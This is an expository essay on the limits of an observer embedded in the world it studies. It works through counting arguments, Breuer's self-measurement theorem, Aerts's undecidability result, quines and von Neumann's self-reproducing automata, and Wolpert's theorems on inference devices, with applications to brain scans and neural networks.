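# Can an observer inside the world hold the full state of a complex system? The limits, and what they mean for knowing minds, brains and AI systems

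## The question and the argument behind it

A person, a camera and a computer are all physical things inside the world they observe, and each can be in only a limited number of distinguishable states. Physicists and philosophers have long asked how much such an observer can know. Part of that question is whether it can know everything about a complicated system, such as a brain, a large artificial neural network, or itself. The question arises for neuroscientists as they try to map whole brains, and for AI researchers, who can read every number in a trained network and still find it hard to explain what the network does.

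### A perfect scan of a brain

Suppose a neuroscientist receives a perfect scan of someone else's brain. The scan records every cell, connection and molecule at a single moment, and it is stored on disks where she can look up any item. What else would she need in order to know all of that brain?

She might want to work out what the brain did at one minute past noon, or to answer ordinary questions about its owner, such as whether he speaks Portuguese. She might want an account of how the brain works that she could understand and pass on to a colleague. She might also suspect that she still didn't know what noon was like for him, and that she could find out only by having a brain in the same state herself.

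Her scan also raises the problem of what counts as "everything". The state of a system is everything about it at one moment that matters at a chosen level of description. For a brain, that level might be atoms or synapses (the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another). For an artificial neural network, it might be activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A full state leaves out nothing at the chosen level, so the phrase "the full state of a brain" is incomplete until someone names the level.

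Computers show how much the choice matters. Ismael (2022), in *Why physics should care about the mind*, describes a computer's state as one long list of the values in its memory and registers. Software engineers almost always think in terms of databases, stored programs and strings of text instead, and many different lists of values can amount to the same database. Physicists use the term coarse-graining for replacing a full state with a smaller description that groups many full states together.

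Nobody yet knows the right level at which to describe a brain. The usual target is the connectome, a map of all the connections between nerve cells. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out that such a map lacks most of the brain's chemistry, including the receptors and ion channels that shape how each cell responds. Substances such as dopamine and serotonin can change how a whole circuit behaves, often with no structural change that a standard microscope would detect. A perfect connectome would give the full state at the level of wiring but could still leave out much of what determines what the brain does next. Andrew Saxe, a computational neuroscientist, told Nautilus that people in his field judge which level is right largely by intuition, and that their intuitions differ widely.

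Once the level is fixed, the size of a state can be measured in bits. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two possibilities, such as whether a switch is on or off. Two switches have four joint settings, three have eight, and each further switch doubles the total, so n bits distinguish 2ⁿ states. Picking out one of M possible states therefore takes log₂ M bits.

Suppose we describe the human brain crudely, as about 10¹⁵ synapses that are each either strong or weak. The brain then has 2 to the power 10¹⁵ possible states, and recording which one it is in takes 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes. Also recording which cells the synapses join would add more than twenty times that amount, and a description of every atom would be vastly larger.

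### Where an observer keeps what it knows

An observer's record is the part of its physical state that carries its information about something. *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026) uses this definition in a simplified model where observers and the things they observe are made of classical particles. In some versions of the model, the record is the observer's entire physical state, while in others it is only half of that state, such as the positions of its particles without their momenta.

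They also note that to learn about a system from a record, the observer needs to know which interaction produced the record and what starting conditions were possible for the system that went into the interaction. A nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a mercury thermometer only if she knows how the scale works and that somebody shook the thermometer down first.

Where an observer ends is partly a matter of choice. If the disks holding the brain scan count as part of the neuroscientist, she has an enormous record from the day they arrive. If only her brain counts, she has recorded very little of the scan but can look up the rest.

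All the observers discussed so far are embedded observers, meaning physical systems in the world they study. An external observer is separate from the system it is trying to know, as the neuroscientist is separate from the man whose brain scan she has on disk. She would instead be an internal observer, one that is part of the system it is trying to know, if the scan were of her own brain or if she tried to record the full state of the laboratory, including herself.

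For an observer inside the world, holding the world's full state looks hopeless. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, starts with an agent larger than its environment, which can hold an exact model of that environment. It then places the agent inside the environment. To model the environment in every detail, the agent must now model itself in every detail, so its self-model, which is only a part of the agent, would have to be as big as the whole. Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* contains an older version of the problem. Its narrator writes his autobiography more slowly than he lives it, so the unwritten part grows as he works.

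### Five things people mean by knowing a state

Someone who asks whether the neuroscientist "knows" the brain on her disks could have any of five things in mind.

Holding a state is the least demanding of them. An observer holds a state if it has a record from which the full state could be recovered, even if it understands none of it. Grigori Guitchounts, who wrote the Nautilus article, recorded 13 trillion numbers from the brains of rats for his doctorate, enough by his estimate to fill 116 billion printed pages. The servers held all of them while he spent a year working out what to say about them, and his finished account took fewer than two dozen pages.

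Having a complete record of a system's state is not enough to predict what the system will do. MIRI describes an agent, smaller than its world, that has the true laws of physics and the exact initial conditions but can work out their consequences only very roughly. More computing power would help that agent, but it does not help in every case. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) imagine a predictor with unlimited storage, precision and speed that must print a 0 or a 1 to forecast what a second machine will do. The second machine reads the printout and does the opposite. The predictor may have correctly determined the outcome, but it still cannot print the right answer.

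Answering questions can be far easier than either. A doctor can tell from a coarse image whether the man has had a large stroke, which is one bit of information. Whether he speaks Portuguese is also one bit, and the scan presumably contains the answer, but nobody knows how to read it off. The theorist David Wolpert has also derived limits in principle on what any device inside a world can observe, predict or remember, whatever the laws of physics.

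It is much less clear what understanding requires. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brains at Harvard, told Guitchounts that a complete connectome would not bring understanding. He compared the brain to New York City, where the data are available but too much is going on at once for anyone to say they understand the place. Jain and Lichtman have since proposed a stricter test: scientists understand a circuit to the extent that they can simulate its activity, predict the effects of damaging it, and generate realistic artificial wiring of the same kind.

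That proposal makes understanding largely a matter of prediction, but other neuroscientists distinguish the two. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries argues that the last decade of AI has shown that people's ability to predict far exceeds their ability to understand. He also thinks that scientists might one day have every relevant fact about the brain and be unable to make sense of them. The roundworm *C. elegans* gives some support to the distinction. It has about three hundred nerve cells, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, yet Jain and Lichtman themselves write that a grand synthesis of its genes, wiring and behaviour has proved elusive.

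Instantiating a state means being in it, or running a process with the same organisation, rather than storing a description of it. The neuroscientist's disks hold a description of a brain at noon, but no thinking happens on them, just as a printed score records a string quartet but makes no sound. Running the scan as a working simulation would come much closer to instantiating the brain, though people disagree about whether the simulation would have the man's experiences.

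### Laplace's intellect

The best-known picture of complete knowledge comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the early nineteenth century, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, he imagined an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and is "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". It would describe the largest bodies and the lightest atom with one formula, and would know both the past and the future.

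Laplace's intellect does all five things at once, or at least the first three, because he gives it enough memory to hold the state of the whole universe and the power to calculate with it. It also learns the positions of things without disturbing them. It appears to stand outside the universe, since otherwise it would have to know the state of its own memory too. Gottfried Leibniz had earlier imagined a similar observer and explicitly required it to have memory. In a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Laplace's Demon*, he says the observer needs "remembrance and intelligence enough".

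According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Laplace probably had God in mind as the intelligence that could predict the future. It says that no intelligence embedded in a world like ours, not even an infinite intelligence, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future. Rummens and Cuypers similarly say that determinism, the view that the present state of the universe fixes all later ones, implies predictability only for an "external" observer, meaning one outside the universe and not just outside the system under study. Svozil, in *Physical Unknowables*, calls a sharp division between an object and an outside observer "a rarely affordable abstraction".

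Quantum physics has since put determinism in doubt. That matters less for the neuroscientist than it might seem, because her problem begins with a single moment. She can ask whether she could hold the state at noon, and the question doesn't assume that this state determines anything about the state a minute later.

### The argument in four premises

Take away Laplace's generous assumptions and an argument against complete knowledge follows. Karl Popper suggested part of it in 1950, when he argued that a physical predictor cannot contain enough information about itself to forecast its own future accurately. In a fuller form it runs:

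1. An observer keeps whatever it knows in a physical record, which is part of its own physical state.
2. A record of a system's full state needs at least as many distinguishable states as the system has.
3. A record that rich is a copy of the system, or turns the observer into one.
4. An observer has limited room, and needs some of that room for thinking.

The conclusion is that complete knowledge of a complex system is impossible, or that it costs the observer its separateness from the system.

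Premise 2 rests on counting. If the system has eight possible states and the record has only seven, at least two states of the system must share a record, and an observer looking at that record cannot tell which of those states the system is in. Premise 4 turns this into a limit. If the observer has b bits in total and uses t of them for thinking, it can hold the full state of an n-bit system only if n is no larger than b − t.

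An internal observer cannot hold the system's full state, at least while the parts of the system can vary independently. Its own b bits are among the system's n, so b cannot exceed n, and any bits it uses for thinking leave too few to record the whole state. Adding memory does not help, because the new memory is also part of the system it has to record. An external observer can avoid this limit by being bigger than the system, as the neuroscientist does when she buys enough disks, so the argument needs premise 3 to rule her out.

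All four premises are disputed, some more than others. People who think the mind is more than a physical system will reject premise 1, which Gonda and colleagues explicitly assume in their model. They also assume that the observer has the background information it needs to interpret its record, but they don't require the record to contain that information. If an observer has to store it too, it needs even more room than the argument allows for.

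Premise 2 is hard to deny for a finite system described at a specified level, and most disputes concern those two conditions. Some infinite structures contain exact copies of themselves. Many fractals, for example, are made of smaller versions of the whole. A critic can also accept the premise but deny that it matters, arguing that nobody who wants to know a brain wants the position of every atom in it.

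Premise 3 attracts the most disagreement. An encrypted copy of the scan has as many states as a brain but lacks a brain's organisation. So the step from a rich enough record to a copy in any interesting sense needs a further argument. Defenders of this step usually appeal to the idea that some knowledge consists in being in a certain state. That idea is behind the philosophers' story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any.

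People dispute premise 4 over how much room the observer has and how much of it must stay free. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* reports that Thomas Landauer's estimate of what people actually remember was well below estimates from rough counts of synapses. On his estimate, the neuroscientist's unaided memory would be far too small to hold her scan. Machines can have much more memory, but *The World Is Bigger!*, a paper on machine learning, describes a setting in which an agent remains constrained by being embedded in its environment, regardless of its capacity. One of the observers that Gonda and colleagues study keeps no room free for thinking or anything else. It uses its entire physical state as its record, which they interpret as complete self-knowledge, but their model leaves out what an observer does with its information.

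## Whether an observer can record the state of a system that contains it

An observer inside a finite system has too few possible records to distinguish all of the system's possible states if the rest of the system can vary independently of the observer.

### Counting the records

Suppose the observer can be in any of N distinguishable states and the rest of the system can be in any of M. If the two vary independently, the whole system has N × M states. The observer can hold at most N different records, so when M is at least 2, some states of the whole system must share a record.

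If an observer's surroundings have M possible states, each record the observer can hold is shared by an average of M states of the whole system. For example, an observer with three bits (eight states) and surroundings with two bits (four states) make up a system with 32 states. The observer's eight records have to cover all 32, so each leaves four possibilities open on average. Seven more bits of memory would give the observer 1,024 records, but the system would then have 4,096 states, and the average would still be four. The observer can lower that average only by absorbing some of its surroundings, and it reaches one only when nothing is left outside.

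The condition about varying independently matters because, if two coins are glued together so that they always show the same face, they have only two joint states, and looking at one coin tells you the state of both.

For finite systems, the counting argument is enough. It applies to past states as well as present ones, because the observer has too few records to tell apart all the states the system could have been in yesterday. The argument fails for continuous quantities. Suppose the observer is a pointer whose exact position is a number with infinitely many decimal places, and the rest of the system is a second pointer of the same kind. Interleaving the digits of the two positions, so that 0.111… and 0.222… give 0.121212…, produces a single number that encodes both. The first pointer therefore has enough possible positions to record the state of both. No real instrument is that precise,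 but classical physics describes positions this way, so a general theorem has to cover the case.

### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher of science Thomas Breuer concluded that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. His argument does not depend on how much an observer can store. He claimed that it holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or partly by chance.

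The theorem is about two maps, which are mathematical rules that take one thing to another. *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements* (2012) calls them the restrictive map and the inference map. The restrictive map takes a state of the whole system and discards everything except the observer. For a room with a camera in it, this map takes the complete state of the room, camera included, to the state of the camera alone. The inference map takes each state of the observer to the set of total states that the observer can infer from it. If the camera's memory holds a picture of a closed door, that set might contain every state of the room in which the door is closed and the camera holds that picture.

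R(s) is the observer's part of a total state s, and I(r) is the set of total states the observer infers when its own state is r. The argument needs two assumptions about R and I.

The first is that the observer's own state is the same in at least two different total states, s and s′, so R(s) = R(s′). This holds whenever something outside the observer can change while the observer stays the same.

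The second is a consistency condition, which requires every total state in I(r) to have r as its observer part. The observer belongs to the system it is drawing conclusions about, so its record is one of the facts about that system as well as information about it. For example, if the camera holds picture 7, the states inferred for the room can't include one in which the camera holds picture 8.

To distinguish s from s′, the observer needs one record that points to s and not to s′, and another that points to s′ and not to s. Suppose that s and s′ are different but share the observer part r. By the consistency condition, I(r) is the only inferred set that can contain s or s′, because every other record belongs to an observer in a different state. If I(r) contains both, an observer with that record cannot tell which of them is the case. If either is missing from I(r), no record points to it.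 Either way, the observer does not have both of the records it needs, which proves the theorem.

In the classical case, according to Mayburov (2007) in *Restrictions on Information Transfer in Quantum Measurements*, an observer cannot record the full state of a system that contains it because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom, or independent ways of varying, than the whole system.

The proof doesn't depend on the number of states, so it also covers the pointer with infinite precision. From any starting arrangement, that pointer can move to a position that interleaves the digits of both pointers' earlier positions, and so records the pair's complete past. But if two present arrangements differ only in where the second pointer is, the first pointer's record is the same for both. So with unlimited precision, Breuer's claim holds for present states but would be false for past ones.

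The proof also doesn't depend on the laws by which the system reached its present state, so it holds whether or not those laws are deterministic. Chance might make a record less reliable, so that the observer has to infer a larger set of total states from it, while strict laws might make that set smaller. But the same record still can't indicate s on one occasion and s′ on another.

In quantum systems, the state of a pair can include facts that belong to neither member separately. Physicists usually obtain the state of one member by averaging over the other, which they call taking the partial trace. For example, two quantum bits can be in an equal superposition of 00 and 11, with the two terms combined by either a plus sign or a minus sign. These are different states of the pair, and somebody outside can tell them apart with a suitable measurement on both bits together. But the partial trace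 gives the first bit the same state in both cases, an even mixture of 0 and 1. If that bit is the observer, the theorem applies to it as it does to the camera.

Breuer concluded from this that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (Breuer 1996) goes further, arguing that a measuring apparatus cannot determine whether the joint state of itself and the system it measured still contains interference terms, which distinguish a superposition from an ordinary mixture of outcomes. The apparatus may systematically register a superposition as a mixture.

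Physicists can accept the theorem and still disagree about what the observer's part of a quantum state is. Mayburov (2008), in *Quantum Information and Wave Function Collapse*, objects that the Schrödinger equation does not determine this part and that Breuer simply assumed the partial trace gives it. On Mayburov's account, the observer's part in any single measurement is one definite outcome, which occurs at random. The observer would then see the superposition collapse, while someone outside would still describe it as intact. This dispute about quantum measurement does not affect the classical theorem.

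### An observer with one bit

The theorem sounds as if it rules out complete knowledge from the inside. The smallest possible example suggests otherwise.

Suppose the observer is a single bit and the rest of the system is another. With the observer's bit written first, the four possible states of the whole system are 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the observer's bit is 0, the system could be in 00 or 01, and if it is 1, the system could be in 10 or 11. Now suppose the two bits interact so that the observer's bit flips if the other bit is 1, and nothing changes if the other bit is 0.

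| Total state before | Total state after | Observer's record |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 11 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 11 | 01 | 0 |

If the observer's bit could have been either 0 or 1 beforehand, the interaction does not reveal the other bit. A record of 0 fits both the first row and the last, so the total state could now be 00 or 01.

Suppose instead that the observer's bit always starts at 0. Then only the first two rows are possible, and the interaction copies the other bit into the observer. A record of 0 means the total state is 00, and a record of 1 means it is 11, so the record determines the present state of the entire system, including the observer's own bit.

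This does not contradict Breuer. The observer can identify 00 but never 01, which looks the same to it. If someone flipped the other bit after the copying, the total state would be 01, but the record would still be 0 and the observer would wrongly infer 00.

An observer whose bit started at 1 would be in the last two rows and could identify 10 and 01 exactly. Each of the four states could therefore be known by some observer with the right history, but no single history would let an observer identify all four. In general, each record can identify at most one total state, so at most N of the N × M states, or one in M, can be known exactly on any one set-up. With ten bits outside the observer, that is at most one in 1,024.

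A one-bit observer has no room to store the fact that it started at 0, so that fact has to come from elsewhere, such as the way a designer built the device. Known starting states matter just as much when an observer measures something separate from itself. If the record need not contain such background information, as Gonda and colleagues assume, the one-bit observer holds the full state of its tiny world.

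The theorem rules out distinguishing every total state, but not knowing some of them. People have tried to draw stronger conclusions from such results. Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics holds that a system has properties only relative to some other system, and that no system can measure itself. According to *Relational Quantum Mechanics and Contextuality* (2023), Rovelli has presented this ban on self-measurement as a consequence of certain impossibility theorems. Critics have challenged that step, so the paper adopts the ban as an axiom instead.

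*Assessing Relational Quantum Mechanics* (2021) makes one such criticism. It accepts that the state of an apparatus cannot fully encode the state of a whole that includes the apparatus, but finds it obscure why a limit on what an observer can infer should change how the system physically behaves. The objection seems right, at least for the classical case, where the one-bit observer can end up with exact knowledge of a total state that includes its own. Rovelli also has a separate argument that does not depend on any theorem. He says that an observer's information is correlation and that "there is no meaning in being correlated with oneself" (quoted in Brown, *Relational Quantum Mechanics and the Determinacy Problem*, 2009). Someone who defines information differently can reject this argument.

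Quantum self-measurement does have its own peculiar limit. *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement* (1998) disputes the usual conclusions about what an automaton could learn by measuring itself. It argues that the automaton could predict and measure the values of two incompatible observables (quantities, such as position and momentum, that cannot both be sharp at once in quantum theory), but could not know both values at the same time.

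### Whether an observer can check its own reliability

Breuer's theorem applies only if something lies outside the observer. If the observer is the whole system, M is 1, every total state has its own record, and the theorem sets no limit. The observer in Gonda and colleagues' model that uses its whole physical state as its record meets this condition. Sven Aerts of the Free University of Brussels later argued that even an observer's own state contains something the observer cannot capture.

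In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2005) describes observation as a series of yes-or-no tests. A system has a property if the test for it would certainly give "yes". A property is classical if the test's answer is settled in advance for every state of the system. The observer is also a physical system, and its state after a test indicates "yes" or "no". That indication is a classical property of the observer, since reading it again gives the same result.

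Under Aerts's definition, an observer observes a property perfectly if its answer is right whatever state the tested system is in. The definition has to be this strict because a broken detector stuck on "yes" might be right half the time without detecting anything. For the same reason, he requires that the observer could also be set up to give the opposite answers, since a "yes" isn't evidence of anything if the observer would have shown "yes" anyway.

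Suppose the observer perfectly observes one of its own classical properties, *a*. Aerts shows that "observes *a* perfectly" is then another classical property of the observer, *p*. If the observer can also observe *p* perfectly, the requirement about opposite answers means there is a state in which it examines itself and answers "no, I do not observe *a* perfectly". But if this answer is correct, Aerts argues, the observer has just made a perfect observation, and the answer should have been "yes".

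The contradiction means that the observer cannot observe p perfectly. Aerts identifies a system's state with the collection of properties the system has in that state, so he concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. He compares the argument to the liar paradox and to Gödel's sentence that asserts its own unprovability. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, one that applies a device to itself and reverses the result.

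A critic could dispute one step of the proof. The "no" is a correct answer about p, but the contradiction requires the observer to be perfect about a, which is a different property. The proof includes no argument that answering correctly about p amounts to observing a perfectly.

Even taken at face value, Aerts's result is only that an observer cannot establish whether its own observation was perfect. Aerts says that real observers can still observe many properties perfectly with a high probability of success. A second observer could check the first, but could not verify its own observation. Aerts sees this conclusion as closely agreeing with Breuer's. Both limit self-observation, but Breuer's observer fails because part of the system lies outside it, while Aerts's observer fails at judging its own accuracy.

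A third argument, from Svozil's *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016), assumes that a system cannot measure its own properties without changing them, and derives a diagonal contradiction from the idea that it could measure them all. Svozil grants that in classical physics the disturbance can be arbitrarily small, for instance when a very light pendulum measures a very heavy one. In quantum physics, an interaction exchanges at least one quantum, which limits how small the disturbance can be. Breuer's argument doesn't depend on disturbance, so it would hold even if a system could measure itself without changing anything. Chris Fields and colleagues have since proved further limits for systems that represent themselves.

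### The map that contains a map of itself

A more popular argument is shorter and has a stronger conclusion. It starts with a perfect map of England spread out on the ground in England. The map must show everything in the country, including itself, so it contains a smaller map, which must contain a still smaller one, and so on without end. People who apply this to minds conclude that no agent can contain a complete description of itself, because it would have to represent itself representing itself, forever.

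An endless series of maps is logically possible. If each map is a thousandth as wide as the one before, they all fit, shrinking towards a single point on the ground. But real maps are made of ink or pixels, and after a few steps the next map would be smaller than a dot. So for physical observers the regress is a problem of limited room, which the counting argument already describes more accurately.

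The regress argument also assumes that a complete description must contain a separate picture of every part, including the description. That assumption is false, and a single instruction in English is enough to refute it:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will write out the instruction itself. The words inside the quotation marks describe only the first half of the line, because the reader can produce the second half by copying. Programmers use the same method to write short programs, called quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine, that reproduce their own source code without opening the file that contains them.

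This is possible in any ordinary programming language, by the logician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose every possible program has a number, and φₙ is whatever program number n computes. Then for any computable rule f that turns program numbers into program numbers, as a rule for editing programs would, there is some program n₀ whose edited version computes exactly the same thing as the original: φ_f(n₀) = φ_n₀.

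Svozil uses the recursion theorem to derive a program that outputs its own description. For any number y, there is a program that ignores its input and prints y. By another standard result, the s-m-n theorem, a computable rule r gives that program's number from y. By the recursion theorem, some program n₀ computes the same thing as program r(n₀). Since program r(n₀) prints n₀, program n₀ prints its own number. Anyone who knows the numbering can recover the complete program from that number.

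The derivation also works for tasks other than printing. If r instead finds a program that counts the characters in program y, the result is a program that calculates its own length. In the same way, a program can analyse or run a copy of itself. So a program can use a complete description of its own source code without a regress.

John von Neumann had found a mechanical version. His design, published posthumously in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), has a constructor that builds whatever machine a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, and a controller that runs the other two in turn. The tape describes these three parts but not itself. The machine first follows the tape's instructions to build a new machine, then copies the tape without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the new machine. The new machine then has everything the original had, including the tape,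 and can reproduce in the same way.

### Source code and running state

Self-printing programs and self-reproducing machines obey the counting limit. Von Neumann's machine follows a pattern in which the tape determines the rest, so one part is enough to specify the whole. The same is true of the glued coins, and of the one-bit observer after it has copied its neighbour. A description can fit inside the system it describes when the system's state is compressible, meaning that a shorter description is enough to recover it.

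Most states are not compressible. A system with 1,000 bits of memory, 900 of which hold its record of the whole, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states but only 2⁹⁰⁰ possible records, so the record can single out at most one state in 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10³⁰. A designer can put the system in a state it can record, but after taking in new information for some time it will almost certainly be in one it cannot.

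Source code is an especially easy case because it stays fixed while the program runs. The contents of the computer's memory and registers, the small stores that its processor works with, change at every step. If a program of a thousand characters runs in a gigabyte of memory, its state at any one moment takes about eight billion bits to record, and printing the source code gives almost none of them.

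Someone who wants to know why a neural network misread a particular photograph needs the network's weights and its activations for that photograph, as well as the code that defines how artificial neurons work in general.

A program can often read any location in its own memory, so it can look up each item in turn. But to keep all the results at once, it has to store them in that same memory, and each write changes part of the state it is recording.

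A machine could instead store a snapshot of its own memory. Suppose it has eight bits of memory and copies the first four into the last four, using a mechanism whose own state is known. Right after the copy, the last four bits determine the state of all eight. The machine then has a complete record of its memory, but only because copying has restricted the memory to 16 of its 256 possible states. The snapshot goes out of date the next time the machine changes any of its first four bits. An external disk would have room for a full snapshot, but the record would then be outside the machine and describe an earlier state. If the disk counts as part of the machine, its state needs recording too.

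A machine has the best chance of recording its own running state if it is deterministic and completely isolated from the outside. Its program, starting state and step count then determine everything in its memory, and counting a billion steps takes only 30 bits. Such a machine might hold a very short record of its full state, but working out the state from that record would mean running a copy of itself, which takes about as much memory as the machine has in total.

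That is no longer possible once the machine accepts input. A program that reads a keyboard receives bits that no earlier description of the program could have included, and a brain receives such bits through the eyes. Each unpredictable bit that leaves a trace in memory adds one bit to the shortest description of the machine's state.

A program can contain a complete description of itself and still be unable to predict what it will do. Svozil calls this description a complete theory of itself, and says that having one is "no entitlement to omniscience". Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and this limit, known as the halting problem, also applies to programs that know their own source code. Svozil also distinguishes having such a theory from finding one. No general procedure would let a system work out its own rules by watching its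 behaviour.

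## Questions a device cannot answer about its own world

Breuer's theorem and the counting argument limit which states an observer's record can distinguish. David Wolpert found a limit on which questions an observer can answer correctly. This limit would hold even if the observer had unlimited memory and computing power, and even if it already held the full state of its world.

Wolpert showed that for every device that answers questions about its own world, there is a question it cannot answer correctly. A person faces a similar limit when asked to answer yes or no to "Will your answer to this question be no?" Either answer is wrong, and neither a better memory nor more time to think would help.

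### Inference devices

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts with ordinary cases of observing, predicting and recalling. In each case, a scientist sets up some equipment, has a question in mind and ends up with an answer. All of this happens in the physical world, so a complete history of the universe would include how she set up the equipment, what she asked and what she concluded.

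Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup function X gives the device's configuration in each history u, usually including the question. The conclusion function Y gives the device's final answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Let Γ(u) be the fact the scientist is interested in, such as the weather at noon. The device weakly infers Γ if, for each value γ that Γ can take, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?" In symbols, whenever X(u) = x, Y(u) must be 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

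Time isn't part of the definition, so it covers prediction, where the device answers before the event, as well as observation and memory, where the event comes first.

A record alone is not enough for inference in Wolpert's sense. His example is a video of a falling tree, encrypted so that a scientist cannot decode it. The file depends on what the tree did, but she can't use it to tell whether the tree fell.

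*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) presents the smallest example, which has three possible histories, in a table.

| History u | Setup X | Conclusion Y | Fact Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

Suppose that Γ is 1 if the sky is cloudy at noon and 2 if it is clear. To find out whether it is cloudy, someone puts the device in setup 1, which leaves histories a and c. The device's conclusion is correct in both, since it is yes in a, where the sky is cloudy, and no in c, where the sky is clear.

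To find out whether the sky is clear, someone uses setup 2. Only history b has that setup. In that history the device's conclusion is no and the sky is cloudy, so the answer is right again. The device therefore weakly infers Γ.

In setup 1, the conclusion varies with the weather, as a real observation would. Setup 2 occurs only when the sky is cloudy, so the device can be right without detecting anything, which still counts as a success under Wolpert's definition.

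### A question for every device

No device can weakly infer every function of the history. To prove this, Wolpert takes the device's own conclusion as the fact in question, so that Γ = Y. The device then needs a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your conclusion no?" The correct answer is 1 when Y(u) is −1, and −1 when Y(u) is 1, so it is always −Y(u). The device would need a setup x for which

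Y(u) = −Y(u) in every history where X(u) = x.

Neither 1 nor −1 equals its own negative, so no such setup exists. The device can answer the opposite question, "Is your conclusion yes?", because either answer is correct.

Wolpert shows how to ask the question without referring to the device, so the problem does not depend on wordplay. Suppose that the universe is deterministic, that different states never develop into the same one, and that Laplace will give an answer at eleven o'clock. Under the laws of physics, each possible state of the universe at eleven in which Laplace is thinking "yes" develops into a particular state by noon. Let V′ be the set of those noon states. Laplace is then asked whether the universe will be outside V′ at noon.

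That question is about where all the particles will be, and it needn't refer to Laplace. But the universe will be in V′ at noon if and only if he answers yes at eleven, so he will be wrong whatever he answers.

Wolpert points out that the result holds even if the device's program contains the correct answer, so Laplace's problem isn't a lack of information. If Laplace is going to answer yes, the correct answer is no, and he could have a note in his pocket with "no" written on it. But if he reads the note and answers no, the correct answer is yes. Waiting until after noon wouldn't help either, because someone could construct a similar question about an event that was already over.

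There is some question that even a team of intellects can't answer, whether or not Laplace designs each one to answer questions the others can't and adds an overseer to pick the right one for each question. The team still gives a single answer, so it counts as one device and has the same limit.

Wolpert's proof assumes nothing about physics. It doesn't rely on quantum uncertainty or on chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the starting conditions grow until a forecast is useless. It would hold in a deterministic world with finitely many states, and for a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can, such as the halting problem. Unlike Breuer's theorem, it doesn't require anything to exist outside the device, so the device could be the entire universe.

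Some related arguments do depend on computability. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018) assumes that every measurement corresponds to a computer program that gives its result, 0 or 1, for each state of a system. The argument lists the programs as the rows of a table and the states as the columns, then swaps every 0 and 1 along the diagonal. The new sequence describes a measurement that differs from each program's results for at least one state. This works only if the system has infinitely many states, because a program for a finite system could list all the results. Wolpert's proof, by contrast, already works for the three histories in his table.

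### Agents that act against a prediction

The idea is older than Wolpert's mathematics. Szangolies names Karl Popper as one of the earliest writers to apply self-reference to physical systems. Part of Popper's 1950 argument against self-prediction was that a machine changes as it takes in information about itself, so that information is always slightly out of date.

In 1960, Donald MacKay argued that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for how learning it would affect that person. Wolpert rejects this as a general claim, because engineers routinely design control systems that allow for the effects of their own outputs. Wolpert also considers parts of Popper's later presentation of the argument formally meaningless, although he reaches a similar conclusion himself.

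A forecast can sometimes allow for its own effect. Suppose a council forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge tomorrow, and more drivers stay away when the forecast is higher. If the council announces n cars, 900 − n/2 will cross. A forecast of 800 would be wrong because only 500 cars would cross, but a forecast of 600 would be correct.

A forecaster may be unable to announce a correct yes-or-no forecast of what an agent will do, because the agent may always do the opposite of what the forecaster announces.

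In the 1960s, the philosopher Michael Scriven used a contrary agent to argue that human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. The agent has the same data and ability to calculate as the predictor, so he can work out the forecast without seeing it and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied that Scriven had assumed that both the predictor and the agent could finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, which depends on the agent's calculations, while the agent has to work out the result of the predictor's. If each needs more computing time than the other has, they can't both have enough.

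That reply doesn't help a predictor who has to announce the forecast. The agent can then be as simple as the machine that Rummens and Cuypers describe, which reads a printout and swaps 0 for 1. Jenann Ismael has since asked what would happen if Laplace's intellect had to reveal its forecast to a counterpredictive device of this kind. If determinism is true, the full state of the world, including the announcement, settles what the device will do, but there may still be no announcement that would be correct.

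In Wolpert's terms, the contrary machine's action is −Y, the negation of the predictor's conclusion, so the predictor cannot infer it. The machine makes something outside the predictor depend on the predictor's own conclusion. A predictor that keeps its forecast secret can be right about the machine, but it still cannot infer its own conclusion.

### Two devices that infer each other

A question that one device cannot answer correctly may be easy for another. Bob can't correctly answer whether his own answer will be no, but Alice can wait for him to answer and write it down. Under Wolpert's second theorem, however, two devices cannot both weakly infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent, meaning that every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other in some possible history.

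Suppose someone asks Bob, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and at the same time asks Alice, "Is Bob's answer no?" Bob is right if their answers match, and Alice is right if their answers differ, so one of them is wrong whatever they answer.

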